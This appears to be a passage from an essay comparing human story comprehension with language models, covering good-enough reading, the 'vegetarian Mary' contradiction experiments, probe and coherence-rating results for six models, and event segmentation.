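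Experiments support those predictions fairly well. Zwaan and Radvansky report that people who read "Roger went to the grocery store" infer that he wanted groceries, but not that he drove there. Readers sometimes anticipate consequences, such as a businessman slipping on a banana peel he hasn't noticed, but psychologists have found this mainly when the story points strongly to one outcome. In one experiment, there was no sign of the expected outcome in readers' minds a sentence later.

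Human readers don't always look for an explanation of everything they read. When researchers told high-school students to explain every process in a text about blood circulation, those students did 10% better on a comprehension task than students who weren't told to. The instruction should have made no difference if the students had already been looking for an explanation of everything. However, a text on blood circulation is harder than most stories.

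*Minimalism versus constructionism* calls the choice between the two theories a false dichotomy, because readers often need the kind of inference that minimalists play down just to fit neighbouring statements together. For example, the two sentences about John's bread and the poisoned knife are next to each other, but a reader can't connect them without working out that there is now poison on the bread. Minimalists and constructionists still disagree about whether readers connect an event with something much earlier when the sentences around it already make sense.

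Readers may not even work out who a pronoun refers to. McKoon (1991), in *Reading*, describes experiments that tested this with short texts. In one text, a woman doing the dishes with a man accidentally scratched him with a knife, "and then she dropped it on the counter". Just after "dropped", a name appeared, and people had to say whether it had occurred in the text. If they had worked out who "she" was, they should have recognised her name faster than his. On average across the texts, they took 669 milliseconds to respond to the name of the person the pronoun referred to and 624 to the name of the other character.

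McKoon's explanation is that both characters were at the centre of attention, so readers attached the new information to the pair and moved on. On this account, readers have to reach a useful understanding under time pressure, and they do more only if they have the time and a reason. People asked about the pronoun in a Winograd sentence get it right about 95% of the time. The question may prompt some of the extra work, much as a question about Box 1 seems to prompt a language model to work out what is in it.

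### Good-enough reading

Fernanda Ferreira and colleagues went further in 2002. *Good-Enough Representations in Language Comprehension* argues that the meaning people take from a sentence often differs from what the sentence says. Ferreira and Patson (2007), in *The ‘Good Enough’ Approach to Language Comprehension*, review the evidence:

- Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although it was Noah's ark.
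- After reading "While Mary bathed the baby played in the crib", most people say that Mary bathed the baby. They make the same mistake when they recall the sentence without a question to mislead them.
- After hearing "The dog was bitten by the man", many students named the dog as the one that bit.

Ferreira and Patson attribute the last mistake to a rule of thumb that the first noun names whoever acts. People may trust this rule more when the result fits what they know about dogs and men. In another experiment, people read a sentence in which a fox shot a poacher. Their brains showed a response that usually follows a grammatical problem, not the N400, which usually follows a word that doesn't fit. The researchers concluded that readers first arrived at the sensible meaning, in which the poacher shot the fox, and then noticed that the grammar conflicted with it.

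Later tests have given the broader theory mixed support, but the difficulty it raises for comparing machines with people doesn't depend on accepting all of it. A language model that gives too high a probability to a cop arresting a criminal, when the sentence says the reverse, errs in the same direction as a student who hears that a man bit a dog and thinks the dog bit the man. A model's bias towards what usually happens therefore can't by itself show that the model lacks something people have.

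Laboratory tests may also make people look more careful than they are. Ferreira and Patson point out that people in an experiment expect questions, so they may work harder than they would in conversation, where the answer often doesn't matter.

### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

In 1993, Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien published a method that doesn't require asking readers anything. People read a story about a woman called Mary, who is a strict vegetarian in one version and likes junk food in the other. Several sentences later, both versions include the sentence "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries." People read that sentence more slowly if they had been told that Mary was a vegetarian.

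The sentence is the same in both versions, so its length and wording can't explain the difference. The sentences just before it can't explain it either, because they lead up to the order equally well whatever Mary eats. Only the earlier description differs. If it still affects how long readers take, they must have kept it in mind or recalled it. Strict minimalists would not have expected this, because the sentence made sense alongside the ones just before it.

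Zwaan and Radvansky take this kind of result as evidence that characters' traits enter the reader's situation model. *Early Sensitivity to Discourse-Level Anomalies* (Stewart, Kidd and Haigh, 2009) describes a more modest explanation called resonance, in which each word automatically activates related material in memory. "Cheeseburger" reactivates "vegetarian", and the clash slows reading, even if the reader isn't searching for an explanation. Minimalists could accept this account too, by counting material recalled so readily as easily available information.

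Psychologists also disagreed about when the slowing starts. In one study it appeared only on the line after the contradiction, as if readers checked the sentence once they had finished it. Stewart and colleagues had 30 people read 16 passages one word at a time. In one passage, a singer called Carly stands either at the side or at the centre of the stage, and four sentences later she moves "to the centre of the stage". Readers who had been told she was already at the centre slowed down at those words. A second experiment found an equally quick reaction to contradictions about characters' traits.

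Carly's story is also better evidence of a situation model than Mary's. In Mary's story, the clash between the words "cheeseburger" and "vegetarian" might be enough to slow readers down. But the contradictory version of Carly's story has already used the phrase "centre of the stage", and repeated words are normally easier to read. Readers still slowed down at the phrase, so the difficulty came from where Carly was standing.

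### The same stories given to language models

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, gave stories like Mary's to six language models. They took 18 pairs of stories from research on human readers and wrote seven more with help from Claude and advice from psychologists. The two stories in a pair differ only in the passage that sets up the contradiction.

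The researchers' closest equivalent to a reading time was the probability each model gave to the sentence about the cheeseburger. All six models gave it a lower probability when Mary was a vegetarian. The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' internal activity to tell contradictory stories from consistent ones, and tested them on pairs the probes hadn't seen. They applied the probes at the end of the contradictory sentence and again at the end of the story. They also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7.

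| Model | Probe at the contradiction | Probe at the story's end | Rating of consistent stories | Rating of contradictory stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek's reasoning | 85% | 60% | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 84% | 63% | 6.2 | 5.0 |

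The models react much as people do when Mary orders, but afterwards most of them rate the story almost as highly as one in which she never cared what she ate. Replacing the rating with a true-or-false question about whether the story was coherent didn't help.

De Langis and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the fall in the probes' accuracy. The models might lose the information as the story goes on, or the information might stay in the activity at the word "fries", where it arose, and the network could still retrieve it later. The second explanation would fit what Tang and colleagues found with the boxes, where networks gathered facts from across the text only once a question required them.

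The researchers lean a little towards the first, because Llama 3.1 70B had the best probe score at the end and the widest gap between its ratings. But Qwen 2.5 72B had an equally good probe score and a much narrower gap. Qwen3 8B had one of the worst probe scores at the end and the second-widest gap, though it writes out its reasoning before it answers, so it had a chance to go back over the story. Six models are too few to settle this, but what a probe can read at the last word doesn't seem to determine a model's answer.

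The study has no human ratings, so the models' ratings are hard to interpret. A human reader might also take off only a point for one odd meal in an otherwise smooth story. Some would assume that Mary had stopped being a vegetarian. The English students in *Finding Flawed Fictions* misjudged about a quarter of the stories, even though they knew to look for plot holes. Still, it is hard to imagine careful readers giving the two sets of stories the same average rating, as Qwen 2.5 7B did.

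Word association could explain part of the reaction at the contradiction itself. A cheeseburger is more likely to come up in a story about someone who sees no point in healthy food than in one about a health-conscious vegetarian, no matter who is ordering. Carly's story would be a stronger test of a language model for the same reason it is a stronger test of people.

The six models have at most 72 billion parameters and date from 2024 or 2025. The leading systems of 2026 would very probably point out Mary's lapse if asked to look for contradictions. It is less obvious whether they would take it into account without being asked, and outside researchers can't train probes on them.

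### Deserts and dogs

These stories contain two kinds of contradiction. In 15 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. Kim, for example, loves dogs but runs away to hide after seeing one. In the other 10 pairs, an event doesn't suit the setting, such as a rainstorm on a holiday in the desert or a man putting on faded jeans for a formal restaurant.

The models reacted more strongly when an event clashed with its setting than when it clashed with a character's traits. Their probabilities shifted further, and the probes were generally more accurate. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned in training that deserts are dry, whereas the fact that Kim loves dogs appears only in the story. A system that relied on general knowledge and tracked the story poorly would show this pattern.

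That is plausible, but the two kinds of story don't separate the two sources of knowledge cleanly. Both require a fact from the story and a fact about the world. Readers have to know what is in a cheeseburger to see a problem with Mary's order, and they have to remember where the family went on holiday to see a problem with the rain. The stories may also differ in how bad the clash is, and with 10 of one kind and 15 of the other, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

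The researchers say that people show no such asymmetry, but their evidence is weak. They measured how long 30 people took to read the critical sentences in each kind of story. The average was 1,968 milliseconds where the setting mattered and 1,914 where a trait did, which was not a significant difference. But these are total reading times, which don't show how much longer people take when there is a contradiction. Readers could slow down by 200 milliseconds in one kind of story and 50 in the other and still have similar totals, if the sentences in the second kind were longer. The researchers didn't compare the slowdowns because they had too little data, so it is still unclear whether people share the models' asymmetry.

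### Joan's mistake

To test whether the models can distinguish an unexpected event from a contradictory one, de Langis and colleagues used a third version of each story, which explains the apparent contradiction away. In Mary's story, her friend Joan overheard people at a party discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed they meant Mary. This version still mentions the vegetarian and the health food, but only Joan has reason to be surprised when Mary orders a cheeseburger.

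If a model has followed this, its internal activity at the order should resemble its activity in the consistent story and differ from that in the contradictory one. The probes' best scores across each network's layers were:

| Stories the probe had to tell apart | Range over the six models |
|---|---|
| Contradictory and consistent | 80–92% |
| Contradictory and explained | 41–64% |
| Consistent and explained | 43–54% |

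The probes barely distinguished the explained stories from the contradictory ones. De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models register something like unexpectedness but lack a robust representation of coherence.

The last row doesn't fit that reading very well. If a model treated the explained story as another surprising order, its activity should differ between the explained and consistent stories about as clearly as it does between the story where Mary really is a vegetarian and the consistent one. But the probes couldn't tell the explained and consistent stories apart either. Perhaps the models' response to the explained story falls between their responses to the other two, or they treat some explanations as sufficient and others not. The two largest models came slightly closer to the right pattern, with 62% and 64% in the middle row against 53% and 54% in the last. But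 a comparison of at most 50 stories can easily produce 60% by luck, particularly when researchers pick the best layer.

People don't pass this test perfectly themselves. O'Brien and colleagues found in 1998 that an explanation like Joan's mistake reduced the slowing at "cheeseburger" but didn't remove it, even though readers knew that Mary was not a vegetarian. The resonance account predicts this, since "cheeseburger" brings "vegetarian" to mind whether or not the vegetarian was Mary. Other psychologists thought the stories were at fault and found, after reworking them, that readers went by the latest state of affairs. If O'Brien's result is right, a human reader would show an in-between reaction to Joan's mistake.

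### Clocks, exams and absurd sentences

The contradiction method makes an ordinary sentence strange, while the story of the peanut in love makes an absurd ending natural. As the section on commonsense described, the romantic ending comes to score better with some language models, but it also does with a crude average of the words in the story.

The same Dutch research included sentences about objects that can't have feelings, such as one in which a girl comforts a clock. Britton, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *On the influence of discourse connectives on the predictions of humans*, report that "clock" produced a large N400 by itself and a smaller one after a story in which the girl talks to the clock about its depression. Language models' surprisal followed the human pattern closely. Here too, talk of depression may have prepared readers for words about comfort without making them imagine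 that the clock was depressed.

Word association affects how people read. In several experiments that Britton and colleagues mention, people found a word that made no sense in its sentence easier to process when related words had come before it, and most language models showed the same effect. But in work by Hess, Foss and Carroll (1995), which Zwaan and Radvansky describe, how fast people could say the last word of a sentence depended on how well the word fitted the situation, not just on its links with the words before it.

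The phrase "even so" can separate the explanations. In a story by Ming Xiang and Gina Kuperberg, Liz fails a history exam, and the story continues, "Even so, she went home and celebrated wildly." Without "even so", the celebration would be baffling. If she had passed, the celebration would be natural without the phrase and odd with it. The phrase has no particular link with parties or exams. It signals the reverse of whatever would normally follow, so readers have to know what that is.

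English readers managed this easily. Their N400 at "celebrated" was even smaller after "even so" than in the ordinary story that needed no reversal, apparently because the phrase left little doubt about what was coming. Britton and colleagues wrote similar stories in Mandarin and Italian and gave them to GPT-2 models trained on those languages. The Chinese model reacted to how plausible a story was and to the connecting words, but it was poor at reversing its predictions. The Italian model's surprisal showed no effect of either plausibility or the connecting words.

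This is the pattern one would expect from a system that associates exams with outcomes but can't reverse the association. However, the models were small and old, and the researchers thought the poor results were probably mainly due to the many critical verbs missing from the models' vocabularies. An earlier study in English had found that the largest of several models came closest to people. The human results also differed between Mandarin and Italian, so there is no single human pattern for a model to match.

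### Where one event ends

People divide what they read into events, such as a train ride followed by a visit to a restaurant. To study this, researchers ask several readers to mark where each event ends and the next begins, then average the marks. *Large language models can segment narrative events similarly to humans* (2025) reports that when GPT-3 did this task, its boundaries correlated with people's and were closer to the average than an individual person's were.

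That GPT-3 came closer to the average than most people did is less impressive than it sounds. Each person marks a few boundaries that nobody else would, and these cancel out in the average, so a system that marked only the obvious boundaries would be closer to it than nearly everyone. GPT-3 learned from the writing of many people, which should help it find the boundaries most of them would agree on.

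Writers also signal the obvious boundaries between scenes by starting a new paragraph or writing "the next morning" or "back at the station". Someone who looked only for such phrases would often agree with human readers without knowing what had happened in either scene. Where people place these boundaries also depends partly on what they are attending to. Readers told to watch for changes of place are more likely to treat a move as the start of something new.

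GPT-3 is also the model that mostly repeated the opening description in the boxes task and, in its own continuations, referred to things that the story said didn't exist. The versions tested may not have been identical. But if the same kind of model can divide a story as people do while losing track of what is in it, dividing a story well doesn't require much of a situation model.

### A different reaction or a missing model

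Similar reactions are therefore weak evidence that a model represents the situation. Some differences in reaction, meanwhile, have causes unrelated to understanding. People have limited memory as they read, so by the time Mary orders, they have stopped thinking about her diet and need a moment to recall it. A language model has the whole story in its input. Copying people's lapses on the stories about tidying would not make a model better at following a story.

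Surprisal and reading time also measure different things, as the story of Anne's star-shaped sprinkles showed, because a reader can accept a detail without having predicted it.

Human readers and models differ more tellingly in the kinds of mistakes they make. A reader who builds a situation model lazily will miss things, as people do when a question puts Moses on the ark instead of Noah. The students who looked for plot holes mostly made this kind of mistake. The language models in that study more often reported contradictions that weren't there, and de Langis and colleagues noticed the same tendency in the models that reason in writing. Given a text about a man called Bill who exercises before and after his walks, Qwen3 8B suggested this might be inconsistent, since walking might already be his exercise.

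Good-enough reading doesn't explain that. Even a rough picture of Bill's day could include both a walk and a workout, so someone who had formed one would have no reason to hesitate. The reaction looks more like that of a system that compares statements and finds two of them slightly inconsistent.

A more charitable explanation is that asking a model to judge a story's coherence prompts it to look for faults. Developers also train these models to be thorough, and a reader who expects an error tends to find one. A tester could check this by leaving out the word "coherent" and asking what Bill did that day, in order. If the model lists the workout, the walk and the second workout without trouble, it understood the events but misjudged the story's coherence.
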